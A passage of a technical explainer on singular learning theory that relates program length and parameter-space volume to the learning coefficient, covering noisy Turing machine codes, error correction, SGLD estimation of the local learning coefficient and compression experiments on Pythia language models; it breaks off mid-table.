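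In singular learning theory, the tolerance ε shrinks as 1/n, because nε grows in proportion to n at any fixed tolerance, while a smaller tolerance adds only a logarithmic term. Bushnaq's bound, by contrast, holds for every ε, so with little data one can choose a coarse tolerance and use a shorter description.

Nobody has yet estimated C for a large network. Bushnaq suggests adapting the sampling methods that estimate the local learning coefficient. Those methods average the loss over examples, whereas C depends on the largest discrepancy over all inputs. A sample of inputs can miss the one where it occurs, which would make the estimate of W_ε too large and the estimate of C too small.

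### A million bits in one weight

When the multiplicity is 1, minus the logarithm of the SLT volume has a slope and a constant:

−log₂ V(ε) ≈ λ log₂(1/ε) + log₂(1/c).

The constant is the number of bits needed to locate the region at a tolerance of 1, if we extrapolate the law to that point. The term with λ is the number of additional bits needed to refine the solution from there to tolerance ε. A description needs both, and λ alone leaves out the constant.

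The constant can be nearly the whole cost. Let a single weight w lie between 0 and 1 with a uniform prior, and let the correct value w₀ hold an incompressible text of one million bits in its binary digits. One way to read the digits is to double the number repeatedly, noting and removing the whole part each time. Each doubling also doubles any error in w, so after a million doublings the error is 2^1,000,000 times as large. If the loss is the square of that error, then with B = 1,000,000

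K(w) = (2^B (w − w₀))².

The loss is at most ε when w is within 2^(−B)√ε of w₀, which gives V(ε) = 2 · 2^(−B) √ε and

−log₂ V(ε) = B − 1 + ½ log₂(1/ε).

The minimal size is one parameter and the minimum is regular, so λ = 1/2. The loss (w − w₀)², which encodes no text, has the same λ. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the λ term is 13.3 bits, while the constant term is 999,999 bits. If ε = 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the two terms are equal only when n is about 2^2,000,000.

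To see the effect on the posterior, suppose another minimum fits the data equally well, has 100 weights that all matter, and has a constant close to zero. Its λ is 50, compared with 0.5 for the text solution. The text solution's lower λ saves 49.5 log₂ n bits, but its constant adds about a million. It becomes more probable than the rival only when log₂ n exceeds about 20,200, which requires roughly 10^6,081 samples. At any sample size that anyone could collect, the posterior gives higher probability to the rival, which has a hundred times the parameters and a hundred times the λ.

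Parameter count can therefore overstate or understate a network's complexity. The surplus tanh units added thousands of weights but little complexity. Here one weight holds a million bits, and neither the parameter count nor λ reflects them. Real networks can't go to this extreme, because a weight stored in 16 bits holds at most 16 bits of information, so the text would need at least 62,500 such weights.

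Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself, partly because they want to compare unrelated regions and use tolerances that are not close to zero. They measure volume as the probability that weights drawn from the initialization distribution land near the trained network. "Near" means that the average KL divergence from the trained network's predictions is below 0.01 nats. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000, which is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits.

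The slope, λ, can account for only a small part of that. It is at most half the parameter count, so at this tolerance its term is at most 15.5 million × log₂ 100, or about 103 million bits. The constant would account for the rest, more than a billion bits. The total is a rough estimate, because the method tends to underestimate volumes and so overstate the bits. It comes to 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 that usually suffice to store one. Some of the excess may come from the prior, because weights that training has pushed far from zero are very improbable under the starting distribution.

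The constant, unlike λ, depends on conventions. Doubling the width of a uniform prior adds one bit to the constant for each weight that becomes harder to locate in the wider range. Program length has a similar weakness, because it depends on the machine. Bushnaq thinks that switching machines typically adds little length, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, on sequences of any fixed finite length, a suitable machine can make Solomonoff's prior favor whatever one likes.

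Their remedy is to measure length on a machine that already has access to all the information one possesses. Describing *Hamlet* takes the full text on a bare machine, but only a few words on one that stores a copy. They prove that a predictor can beat Solomonoff induction on such a machine only to the extent that the predictor's own code contains information about the data. In the same way, an architecture with the million-bit text built in would need almost no volume to specify it, and the constant would be close to zero.

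### Two conjectures

If program length and parameter volume measured the same thing, a learner with either prior should nearly match a learner with the other. Bushnaq states this as two conjectures. The first concerns a learner that uses programs on a machine M with limited time and memory. For every setting w* of a network family f that M has the resources to simulate,

total loss ≤ C(w*, ε, f) + K(f) + n(ε + ε̃) + total loss of w*,

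where K(f) is the length of a program that simulates the architecture and ε̃ allows for rounding. The second concerns a learner that uses the network. For every program μ* on M,

total loss ≤ K(μ*) + C(M, ε, f) + nε + total loss of μ*,

where C(M, ε, f) is the cost in bits of building M out of weights. If both held, replacing programs by networks would be little more than a change of programming language.

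Bushnaq guesses that something like the first conjecture is true. One reason to expect this is that a random program can begin with a simulator of the network and continue with random digits, which the simulator reads as weights. The simulator appears with probability about 2^(−K(f)), and the digits land in W_ε with probability about 2^(−C) if rounding has little effect. Weight settings that occupy a large volume therefore also get a large share of the program prior.

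The second conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Bushnaq's definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials of a fixed degree. A polynomial can't run an arbitrary program, and there is no reason to expect a uniform prior over its coefficients to resemble a prior over programs. The conjecture is more plausible for transformers with chain of thought, which write out intermediate text and read it back before answering. This repetition lets them simulate a machine with limited time and memory. Bushnaq at first expected this ability to be enough for a proof, but could not complete one.

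The difficulty is that the bits after the end of a program can take any value, while a network's unused parameters are restricted. In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq describes a scheme in which each ReLU unit stores one bit of the program. A short program leaves many units unused, and these must not disturb the computation. A very negative bias keeps an unused unit switched off, so its other weights can take almost any value. But the bias has to stay very negative, and the other weights must not grow large enough to overcome it.

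Even mild restrictions on unused units add up. If keeping a unit silent rules out half the range of its bias, each unused unit adds one bit to the network's effective complexity. A million unused units would then add a million bits to a network that runs a 1,000-bit program. Storing the program inefficiently would do no harm if every leftover degree of freedom were completely unconstrained, but Bushnaq found no scheme with that property.

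In Bushnaq's attempts, the loss appears as a factor greater than 1 in front of K(μ*). This is more serious than an added constant because the gap grows with the length of the program. With a factor of 3, the bound is 3,000 bits for a 1,000-bit program and 3 million bits for a million-bit program. These are only upper bounds, so the network may still do better without simulating a machine. Bushnaq had not tried recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step.

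### Changing the prior instead

One can also keep the transformer and choose a prior that suits it. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) put extra tokens before the input, one for each cell of a program tape. The learned values of these tokens hold the program, and the other weights act as an interpreter. A prior that gives probability 2^(−program length) to the weights for each program, and zero to all other weights, then reproduces the program prior for machines with the same limits.

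That result assumes the preference for short programs, whereas the second conjecture requires it to arise from a uniform prior. A later construction in the same paper comes closer by using a mixture of Gaussians as a prior shared across many weights, and by counting a distribution of settings instead of a single one. Tape cells beyond the end of the program then incur no penalty, because they can follow the prior without affecting the output. This is the padding that Bushnaq was looking for, but the prior's parameters are adjusted to fit the construction.

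If one instead writes down every weight with the same number of bits, the code length in this construction grows with the length of the tape and the number of layers, even for a short program. This doesn't refute the second conjecture, because such a code specifies one exact setting of the weights, while C counts every setting that computes nearly the same function. Many of those settings might differ in the unused cells.

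The number of weights also depends on where the network stores its program. Shaw and colleagues consider moving the program from the extra tokens into the weights of the ordinary layers. The width of the layers then grows in proportion to the program's length, so the number of weights grows with the square of that length. Their proofs cover transformers that read the whole input at once. They leave open the case in which a transformer generates intermediate text, because its attention can't look ahead, which makes changes to the tape harder to represent.

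Musat proves a result about the best single looped transformer instead of the whole prior. Suppose training finds the global minimum of the loss plus a suitably scaled penalty on the weight norm. As the task grows more complex, the resulting function compresses the data almost as well as the best choice under a prior proportional to 2^(−K(f)). Compression is measured by the length of the program plus the bits needed for the data given the program, and the ratio of the two totals tends to 1. Musat's doubts about random weights also apply to the full posterior under common priors such as the Gaussian, where the agreement probably fails.

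## Turing machines as minima of a loss

Bushnaq treats programs and network weights as separate things and makes conjectures about how well one can imitate the other. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, instead place programs in a continuous parameter space. A correct program is then a minimum of a loss and has its own learning coefficient.

### Codes with uncertain entries

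A Turing machine has a head that reads a tape of symbols one cell at a time, and at each step the machine is in one of finitely many states. Its code is a table with one row for each symbol-state pair. Each row lists the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, right or stays put. With N symbols and M states, the table has MN rows.

Clift and colleagues replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution over the values it could take. An entry that said "accept" might now say "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01. Ordinary programs are the corners of this space, where every distribution puts all its probability on one value. A distribution over N symbols has N − 1 free numbers, one over M states has M − 1, and one over three directions has 2. Each row therefore has M + N free numbers, and the whole space has

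d = MN(M + N)

dimensions.

A universal machine, which can simulate any other machine from its code, runs these noisy codes. Each time it reads an entry, it draws a new value from that entry's distribution. Clift and colleagues give the example of a small machine that shifts a string left by the number on a counter. Suppose the counter holds 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the machine drew the number only once, it would shift the string by zero or two places. Because it draws again at each reading, it shifts the string by one place with probability 1/2, and by zero or two places with probability 1/4 each.

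The task gives a set of inputs and the correct final state for each. The loss K is the average, over the inputs, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the machine is in the correct state after a fixed number of steps. An ordinary program that always answers correctly has K = 0. Noisy codes can also have K = 0, because an entry that the universal machine never uses can hold any distribution. The minima therefore usually form extended sets, like the cross and the curve in the two-weight network, and λ can fall below d/2.

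### A short program keeps λ low

Let q be the task, and let c(q) be the smallest product of states and symbols that any correct machine uses. Clift and colleagues prove that

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) c(q).

To see why, let M′ and N′ be the numbers of states and symbols used by the correct machine for which their product is smallest. While running this machine, the universal machine reads only the M′N′ rows for those states and symbols, so the other rows can hold anything. Only M′N′(M + N) directions can therefore affect the loss, and each contributes at most 1/2 to λ.

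For example, if the universal machine allows ten states and ten symbols, the space has 2,000 dimensions and d/2 is 1,000. If a machine with two states and three symbols can perform the task, c(q) = 6, so λ is at most 60. Writing out the six rows takes about 6 × log₂ 300 ≈ 49 bits, since each row is one of 10 × 10 × 3 possibilities. Up to the factor log₂ 300, c(q) is the length of the shortest program in this format.

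The inequality bounds λ only from above. A short program therefore keeps λ low, but a low λ doesn't imply that a short program exists. The proof adds the full 1/2 to the bound for every direction in every row that the machine uses, although many misreadings in those rows may be harmless. If a task needs a thousand rows but most errors in them don't change the answer, λ can be far below the bound.

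### Looking for the letter A

Clift and colleagues tried the theory on a task they call detectA. The input is a string of A's and B's, and the machine should end in the state "accept" if the string contains an A and in "reject" otherwise. The machine has two states and three symbols (A, B and the blank), so the space has 30 dimensions, and λ would be 15 if the model were regular.

The theorem does not improve on the bound of 15 here. Any correct machine has to search the whole string, and since the strings vary in length, it reads a blank after the shorter ones. It therefore uses all three symbols and both states, so c(q) = 6 and the bound is ½ × 5 × 6 = 15. Clift and colleagues get a better bound from a particular noisy solution that can be varied in 14 directions without affecting the answers. The remaining 16 directions give λ ≤ 8.

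They also estimated λ by sampling codes from a version of the posterior in which a temperature T weakens the influence of the data. In theory, the total loss of the sampled codes grows linearly with T, with slope λ. The estimates below are averages over four datasets of 200 strings each, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Longest string | λ at T ≈ log 500 | λ at T ≈ log 1000 |
|---|---|---|
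| 7 | 8.1 (3.5) | 6.5 (2.1) |
| 8 | 4.6 (1.2) | 4.4 (1.1) |
| 9 | 5.3 (2.4) | 4.0 (1.9) |
| 10 | 3.2 (1.2) | 3.4 (1.0) |

All the figures are well below 15, and all but one are below 8. Clift and colleagues present them as rough, since accurate ones would need much longer sampling runs.

Another reason for caution is that the sampler may have spent much of its time among codes that do not check for an A. If the theory behind the estimates holds at these settings, the sampled codes have an average excess loss of λT/200, which is between 0.10 and 0.25 nats. A code can do about that well without solving the task, because most random strings contain an A. When the longest string has seven letters, a code that ignores its input and accepts with a fixed probability of about 97 percent has a loss of only 0.13 nats. When the longest has ten, the best code of this kind has a loss of 0.09. If the sampler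 did spend much of its time among such codes, that would also help explain why the estimates fall as the strings get longer, because ignoring the input then gives a lower loss.

Clift and colleagues call wrong programs that attract the posterior in this way "siren minima". As with the simple and complicated solutions in the section on degenerate minima, a wrong program with a low λ can outweigh a correct one until there is enough data. With 200 examples and a correct solution at λ = 8, this can happen for any wrong program whose excess loss is below 8 × ln 200 / 200 ≈ 0.21 nats. Clift and colleagues suggest that siren minima may be one reason attempts to find programs by gradient descent often get stuck.

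The second task, parityCheck, is to decide whether a string contains equally many A's and B's. The paper's machine for it crosses out one A and one B at a time and uses six states and four symbols. The space has 240 dimensions, so a regular model would have λ = 120, but the estimates lie between 3.9 and 4.4. These are similar to the estimates for detectA, although this machine has 24 rows instead of 6. Either most of those rows add little to λ, or the sampler again found codes that only partly solve the task. The implied excess loss is 0.22 to 0.25 nats, about half that of the best code that ignores its input.

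### Which entries matter

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, connect the shape of the loss near a program to the way the program works. They measure the effect of errors in the code one at a time. Let wᵢ be the probability of one particular misreading, such as reading "reject" where a certain row says "accept". The influence function gᵢ(x) counts the reads at which this misreading, if it happened only once in the whole run, would make the final answer on input x wrong. Near a correct program, the probability of a wrong answer on x is therefore about

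p(x) ≈ g₁(x)w₁ + g₂(x)w₂ + ⋯ + g_d(x)w_d.

In the model of Clift and colleagues, the loss on an input x is −ln(1 − p(x)), which is close to p(x) when p(x) is small. The loss therefore rises linearly from the corner that represents the program. Murfet and Troiani change the model so that the loss rises quadratically. With a small probability μ, they replace each answer, whether the correct one or the machine's, with a fair coin toss. Once p(x) is much smaller than μ, the loss is proportional to p(x)², so one can study the polynomial H, the average of p(x)² over the inputs, instead of the loss.

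This change also affects the earlier bounds, which add 1/2 per direction because they assume the loss rises quadratically. If it rises linearly, each direction contributes 1, which doubles the bound to (M + N)c(q) and raises the bound for detectA from 8 to 16. Murfet and Troiani suggest that μ could be too small to notice in an experiment. If so, the quadratic region is also too small to matter at that experiment's sample sizes, and the volumes shrink twice as fast as λ predicts. All the exponents double, so the ranking of programs by exponent stays the same.

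For H, the second derivative for misreadings i and j is twice the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. The Hessian is therefore invertible exactly when no influence function is a weighted sum of the others, meaning that no combination of other misreadings can reproduce any one misreading's pattern of effects on the answers.

Programs with separate branches are a simple example. Suppose a program first sorts its inputs into two kinds and then handles each kind with its own rows. An error in a row for one kind never affects the output for an input of the other kind, so the product of the two influence functions is zero on every input. The Hessian entries that pair a row from one set with a row from the other are therefore all zero.

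Murfet and Troiani work out all 30 influence functions for a natural detectA machine, which moves right over B's and stops when it finds an A. They run it for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. Twenty-four of the 30 possible misreadings never change an answer when they occur alone. The other six are these:

| Symbol and state | Misreading | Inputs it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | enters "accept" instead of "reject" | B |
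| A, reject | enters "reject" instead of "accept" | BA |
| A, accept | enters "reject" instead of "accept" | A, AB, AA |
| B, reject | enters "accept" instead of "reject" | B, BA, BB |
| B, reject | stays instead of moving right | BA |
| B, reject | moves left instead of right | BA |

The second row shows how a program's behavior affects the geometry. On the input A, the machine can still accept after misreading this entry once, because it is still on the A and has another step left. On BA, it reaches the A only at the last step, so a misreading there prevents it from accepting.

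Three of the six misreadings cause errors only on BA, so their influence functions are multiples of each other and the Hessian has rank 4. Murfet and Troiani call it remarkable that only four of the 30 directions are nondegenerate. The low rank is partly due to the choice of inputs, though, because influence functions on six inputs can't have a rank above 6 for any machine.

The rank is also a misleading guide to λ here. Moving in a flat direction among these six requires raising one error probability while lowering another, but at the corner corresponding to an exact program, every error probability is zero and can only rise. Murfet and Troiani note that these directions point out of the space of codes. All six misreadings therefore count, and each adds 1/2, so λ is at least 3. The other 24 matter only when two or more errors occur in the same run. They raise p at most quadratically and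 H at most as a fourth power, so each adds at most 1/4, and λ is between 3 and 9 for this machine and these inputs.

Second derivatives don't determine λ, and for higher orders Murfet and Troiani use the Newton polyhedron, a standard construction. Each term in the power series of H becomes a point whose coordinates are its exponents, so w₁²w₂⁴ becomes (2, 4). The polyhedron is the smallest convex region that contains these points and every point at least as large as one of them in every coordinate. If l is the smallest number for which (l, l, …, l) lies in the region, then λ ≤ 1/l. For w₁²w₂⁴ the diagonal enters the region at (4, 4), which gives λ ≤ 1/4, the exact value from the earlier table. In general this is only an upper bound. The terms of H count combinations of errors that make the answer wrong. If a program tolerates more errors, its H has fewer low-order terms, which moves the polyhedron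 away from the origin and lowers the bound.

### Reading an entry three times

The effect is clearest in error correction. Suppose a program depends on one entry that returns the wrong value with probability w. If the program reads the entry once, then p = w and H = w², so λ = 1/2.

Now suppose the program reads the same entry three times and goes with the majority. The answer is wrong only if at least two of the three reads are wrong:

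p = 3w²(1 − w) + w³ = 3w² − 2w³.

For small w, H is about 9w⁴, so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the share of good settings is about 58 times as large as with one read. With five reads, the vote can correct two errors, and λ falls to 1/6. In general, a vote that corrects C errors gives λ = 1/(2(C + 1)).

The saving depends on the rule that every read draws a new value. If the universal machine drew a value once and kept it for the whole run, all three reads would agree, the vote would change nothing, and λ would stay at 1/2. It also depends on the program reading one entry repeatedly. Suppose instead that the code contains three separate copies of the entry, with error probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃. Then

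p ≈ w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃,

and λ = 3/4. Each copy adds only 1/4, but there are three of them, and together they add more than the single unprotected entry did.

### The cost of the voting code

A program that takes votes needs extra rows to collect and compare the reads, and errors in those rows can also make the answer wrong. Each unprotected misreading in the voting code adds 1/2 to λ, while each misreading that the vote protects against lowers λ by 1/4. If the voting code has ten unprotected misreadings, it adds 5 to λ, so it has to protect against more than 20 others to reduce λ overall. A voting routine shared by many parts of a long program could do this, but one in a short program probably wouldn't.

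No program of this kind can protect everything. The last time the machine writes its state, no later step can correct a mistake. Murfet and Troiani therefore prove their result only for a chosen set of allowed errors, with every other entry held exact. If the set contains d_J possible misreadings and the program gives the right answer whenever at most C of them occur, then

λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1)),

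where λ_J is the learning coefficient of the restricted model. The 24 harmless misreadings of the detectA machine form such a set with C = 1, so λ_J is at most 6, half of what it would be in a regular model with 24 parameters. The program does not survive every pair of errors from this set. On the input A, two of them together can make it reject.

Murfet and Troiani leave open whether adding error correction to a program lowers its λ in the full space, where the voting code and the final write can also fail. They say that any answer must specify which errors can occur. Engineers have long known that the problem is hard in practice, and reliable Turing machines that also tolerate faults in their own correction mechanism require elaborate constructions.

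### Programs with the same answers

Two correct programs give the same answers on every input of the task, so they have the same likelihood on every dataset. A Bayesian who considers only exact programs can prefer one only because of the prior. Once each program has a neighborhood of noisy codes, the posterior can favor one neighborhood even if the prior is uniform, because errors do less damage in one program than in the other. If the λ's differ by 5, as they would with 20 protected entries and a voting routine that added nothing to λ, the odds in favor of the neighborhood with the smaller λ grow like n⁵, a factor of 10²⁰ at 10,000 examples, up to constants and logarithms.

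Murfet and Troiani use the term "structural Bayesianism" for the view that, among models that predict equally well, the posterior can in this way favor some internal structures over others. The preferred program need not be the shortest. A program with a voting routine is longer than one without, but the bound based on program length still allows it to have the lower λ. Murfet and Troiani also see structural Bayesianism as a reason to study the inner workings of neural networks mathematically, although their theorems concern only Turing machines.

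The evidence for the effect is so far mostly theoretical. Murfet and Troiani compare two detectA machines, the natural one and a stranger one that Clift and colleagues found by sampling codes. They calculate one influence function for each machine, for the misreading that leaves it in "reject" after it finds an A. The two functions are identical, so the machines' geometry does not differ in this direction. They do not calculate the full λ of either machine.

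### The choice of universal machine

All these values depend on how the universal machine executes a code. The machine used in both papers scans the whole table at every step and compares each row with the current symbol and state. It draws new samples for every comparison, and if the current state is uncertain, it also redraws the earlier entries that produced that state. Within a single step, the machine can therefore read the state as "reject" in one comparison and "accept" in the next. Murfet and Troiani describe this as an unusual model of noisy execution.

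They accept that a different universal machine would give a different geometry and think it unreasonable to expect a single correct one. In an extreme case, a universal machine could recognize part of a program and look up its result in a stored table, so the internal structure of that part would not affect the loss. In their view, structure belongs to the process of running a program and cannot be found in the table of rows alone. Clift and colleagues see a practical use for the freedom to choose the universal machine, since adding built-in subroutines to it would change the λ's and might remove some of the siren minima.

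A theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of machine. Murfet and Troiani know of no similar theorem for their construction and say it is unclear what one could state. They derive the sampling rule by encoding the universal machine in linear logic, a formal system that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption, and other encodings might give other geometries. They claim only to have constructed one map from programs to minima that preserves structure.

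Two simplifications limit the results further. The universal machine handles only a fixed set of symbols and states, though one can enlarge the set to cover any finite collection of programs. Every run also lasts the same number of steps. A correct program may halt early, but an error can send it into a loop, so the geometry can depend on the number of steps even when the program's output does not.

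Murfet and Troiani call λ a starting point and expect lower-order terms in the free energy to play a significant role, particularly for programs. Running time can affect these terms. Suppose a program reads an entry a million times and any error ruins the answer. Then p is about 1,000,000w. λ is still 1/2, as it is for one read, but the share of good settings is a million times smaller, which adds 20 bits to the constant term for each such entry. In a program with 100 such entries, the repeated reads add about 2,000 bits, compared with 664 bits from the λ term at 10,000 examples.

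## Code length, compression and measurements on trained networks

Researchers can work out the geometry of a small Turing machine by hand, but for a trained network they have to rely on measurements, such as how far the network can be compressed before its loss rises. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues relate compressibility to λ with a theorem about codes and experiments on language models of up to 6.9 billion weights.

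### Sending the model before the data

Suppose a sender wants to transmit n data points, and the receiver already knows the network's architecture. In a two-part code, the sender first describes one distribution p that the network can represent, and then sends the data in a code built for p, which spends −log p(x) on a data point x. A sender who knew the true distribution q could build the code for q and skip the first part. The redundancy is the excess over that ideal length:

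R_n = length of the description of p + Σ log( q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ) ).

To encode 10,000 coin tosses, the sender might pick the probability of heads from a list of 100 evenly spaced values, which takes 6.6 bits. A list of 10,000 values would take 13.3 bits and barely shorten the code for the tosses, since the tosses only determine the probability to within about 0.005. In general, a regular model needs about √n values for each of its d parameters, so the redundancy is (d/2) log n plus a bounded term.

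The theorem of Urdshals and colleagues covers singular models. For any true distribution that the model can represent, a two-part code exists with

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

These are the same complexity terms as in the free energy.

The proof uses a grid of functions instead of a grid of weights. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions such that every distribution the model can represent is within a KL divergence of ε from some entry. The length of each entry's codeword is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of weight space that computes the entry to within ε. An entry that takes up 1/8 of the space gets 3 bits, and one that takes up 1/1,024 gets 10. With n = 10,000 and ε = 1/n, the minimum of w₁² + w₂² from the earlier table takes 13.6 bits to encode, and the minimum of w₁²w₂⁴ takes 2.4.

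Such a code exists only if the shares add up to at most 1. The sum can be larger because neighboring regions overlap. But if no setting of the weights lies in more than k regions, the sum is at most k, so adding log₂ k bits to every codeword is enough to make the code possible. The list can be chosen so that k stays bounded.

The sender then transmits the entry closest to the maximum-likelihood distribution, with ε proportional to 1/n. Over n data points, the imprecision adds a bounded amount, about nε, to the code length. The codeword has length −log V(ε), which gives the terms in λ and m.

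The volume law describes the region around the truth, but the codeword depends on the region around the transmitted entry, which changes with the data. Urdshals and colleagues assume that the model gives every outcome at least a fixed positive probability. KL divergence then behaves like a squared distance, so the region around the entry lies between two regions around the truth whose tolerances differ only by a constant factor. This leaves λ and m unchanged.

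The best tolerance ε shrinks like 1/n. A finer list lengthens the description without improving the fit, since even the maximum-likelihood distribution has an error of order 1/n. A coarser list shortens the description only logarithmically and lengthens the code for the data by much more. Minimizing λ log(1/ε) + nε gives ε = λ/n.

The theorem also assumes that the data points are independent, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each chunk of text that fits in the network's context window as one data point. This is reasonable for pretraining, when the network learns to predict text from a large collection, but it does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

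### Bits per weight

Nobody stores a network with the code from the theorem. In practice, engineers round each weight to a grid. To connect the two, Urdshals and colleagues compare volumes. A grid with spacing h divides the space of d weights into cells of volume h^d, and the region within tolerance has a volume of about ε^λ. If a cell may be as large as that region, then h^d = ε^λ. Each weight needs about 1/h grid values, or log₂(1/h) bits, which gives

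bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

At ε = 10⁻⁴, this is 6.6 bits for a regular model and 0.13 bits for a model with λ = d/100.

The weak step is the comparison of volumes, which Urdshals and colleagues call a surrogate. Rounding is safe only if the cell fits inside the region, and a cell with a small enough volume can still be too wide in one direction. Suppose K = w₁², with a second weight w₂ that has no effect on K, and ε = 10⁻⁸. The formula gives a spacing of 0.01, or 6.6 bits per weight. Rounding w₁ on that grid can cause an error of 0.005 and a loss of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2,500 times the tolerance. A safe grid for w₁ has a spacing of 0.0002, which takes about 12.3 bits. A uniform grid also uses 12.3 bits for w₂, although w₂ needs none.

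The formula is therefore closer to an average over weights under an ideal allocation of bits. The difference between this average and the precision a uniform grid needs grows with the share of idle weights. If ten weights out of 1,000 behave like w₁ and the rest do nothing, λ is 5 and the formula gives 0.13 bits per weight, but a uniform grid needs about 14 bits per weight to be safe.

If the loss is quadratic and the rounding errors are independent, rounding the weights to a uniform grid with spacing h raises the loss on average by h²/24 times the total curvature (the sum of the second derivatives over all the weights). Halving h then divides the rise by four, whatever the learning coefficient λ is. So as long as the loss is quadratic in at least one direction, the number of bits per weight needed to keep the average rise below ε grows like ½ log₂(1/ε), as in a regular model. Idle directions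 reduce the number of bits only by lowering the total curvature.

### Estimating λ by disturbing the weights

To test the connection in a real network, one needs a value for λ. Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient by disturbing the trained weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises. The disturbed settings come from a distribution proportional to

exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² ),

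where w* is the trained setting. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly a high loss counts against a setting, and the localization strength γ pulls the weights back toward w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ ( average of L_n over the disturbed settings − L_n(w*) ).

The volume law explains why this works. Near a minimum with multiplicity 1, the volume of settings with an excess loss below e is proportional to e^λ. If we ignore the pull toward w* and the noise in the training loss, the excess loss of a sampled setting has a density proportional to e^(λ−1) exp(−nβe). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. For a regular minimum with ten weights and nβ = 1,000, the average excess loss is 0.005 and the estimate is 5.

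Watanabe's theory recommends β = 1/log n. With a million data points, this makes nβ about 72,000.

Drawing the samples takes the most computation. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. At each step, the sampler computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, moves the weights slightly toward lower loss and toward w*, and adds Gaussian noise. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step. The sampler takes time to spread out from w*, so one discards the early samples.

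The settings need careful tuning. If the steps are too small, the sampler does not spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate can be too high or the calculation can fail. A strong pull outweighs the effect of the loss. With a weak pull, the sampler may move into a region with a lower loss than w*, which makes the estimate negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) interprets a negative estimate as a sign that the trained network was not at a minimum.

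For a quadratic loss, the size of that last effect is easy to calculate. A direction in which the loss has second derivative s should add 1/2 to λ. With the pull, it adds

½ · s / (s + γ/(nβ)).

Directions with curvature much larger than γ/(nβ) contribute almost fully to the estimate, while flatter ones contribute little. The estimate is therefore reliable only if γ/(nβ) is small compared with the curvatures that matter.

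### Tests on networks with known λ

For their test on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. Networks in the largest class had up to 40 hidden layers, with widths between 500 and 3,000. To make the targets more realistic, they reduced the rank of each weight matrix with probability one half. They ran sampling chains for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and used only the last tenth of the steps for the estimate.

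Over 545 runs, the estimates followed the exact values closely across the whole range of sizes, both at the exact minimum and at a minimum reached by training. The pull was weak in these experiments, with γ = 1 and up to a million data points, so γ/(nβ) was as low as 0.000014. Lau and colleagues had to tune the sampler separately for each size class, and some chains still became unstable and produced no estimate.

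Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, ran two further checks on small ReLU networks. First, they compared SGLD with a slower sampler that computes gradients on the full dataset and corrects numerical errors. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers gave nearly identical estimates for dataset sizes from 100 to 100,000. Second, they multiplied one layer's weights by a constant and divided the next layer's by the same constant, which leaves the function unchanged. The estimate stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but the step size for each layer had to change with the rescaling, and Furman and Lau set the step sizes by hand using the known constant.

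These checks show that the sampler behaves consistently on nonlinear networks, but they can't show that the estimate is correct, because no exact value is available for comparison. Furman and Lau write that the estimate's correctness can't be determined until mathematicians derive exact values.

The theory of the sampler also has gaps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) concludes that the SGLD estimate is probably biased even with unlimited data, by an amount that depends on the step size. Neural networks also typically violate the assumptions of the theorems that guarantee convergence. Choosing a better sampler helps somewhat. *From Global to Local* compared several samplers on deep linear networks of up to about 100 million parameters and found that the ones that adapt the step size to each weight were more accurate.

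Scherlis and Belrose's direct volume estimates need only a few samples, while SGLD needs many passes through the data to converge. The direct estimates also work far from a minimum and don't need a term that pulls samples toward w*.

### Comparing runs of the same network

When the true λ is unknown, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between networks that differ in only one respect. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs and varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not be used to tell those runs apart.

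This is better evidence than a single estimate, because a constant bias in the estimator would not change the order of the runs. But a bias that depends on the network's curvature could change the order, since the training settings also affect the curvature.

### The Pythia experiments

The largest comparison with compression uses Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from many points in training. Urdshals and colleagues used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and checkpoints from between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared to become unstable.

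Urdshals and colleagues compressed each model by clipping every weight to a range from −M to M and rounding it to one of a set of evenly spaced values. They chose the M that gave the lowest loss after rounding. The critical number of levels, n_q, is the smallest number of intervals at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, a rise of 0.5 lowers the typical probability of the correct next word or word fragment by 39 percent. They picked 0.5 because the loss starts to climb steeply around that point. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

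For every model, the critical n_q rose with the estimated LLC. Over part of training, a straight line fitted the relation with an R² of about 0.98 or more, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Checkpoints outside that part did not enter the fits. Urdshals and colleagues also tried several other ways of damaging or compressing the models:

| Method | What it does | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
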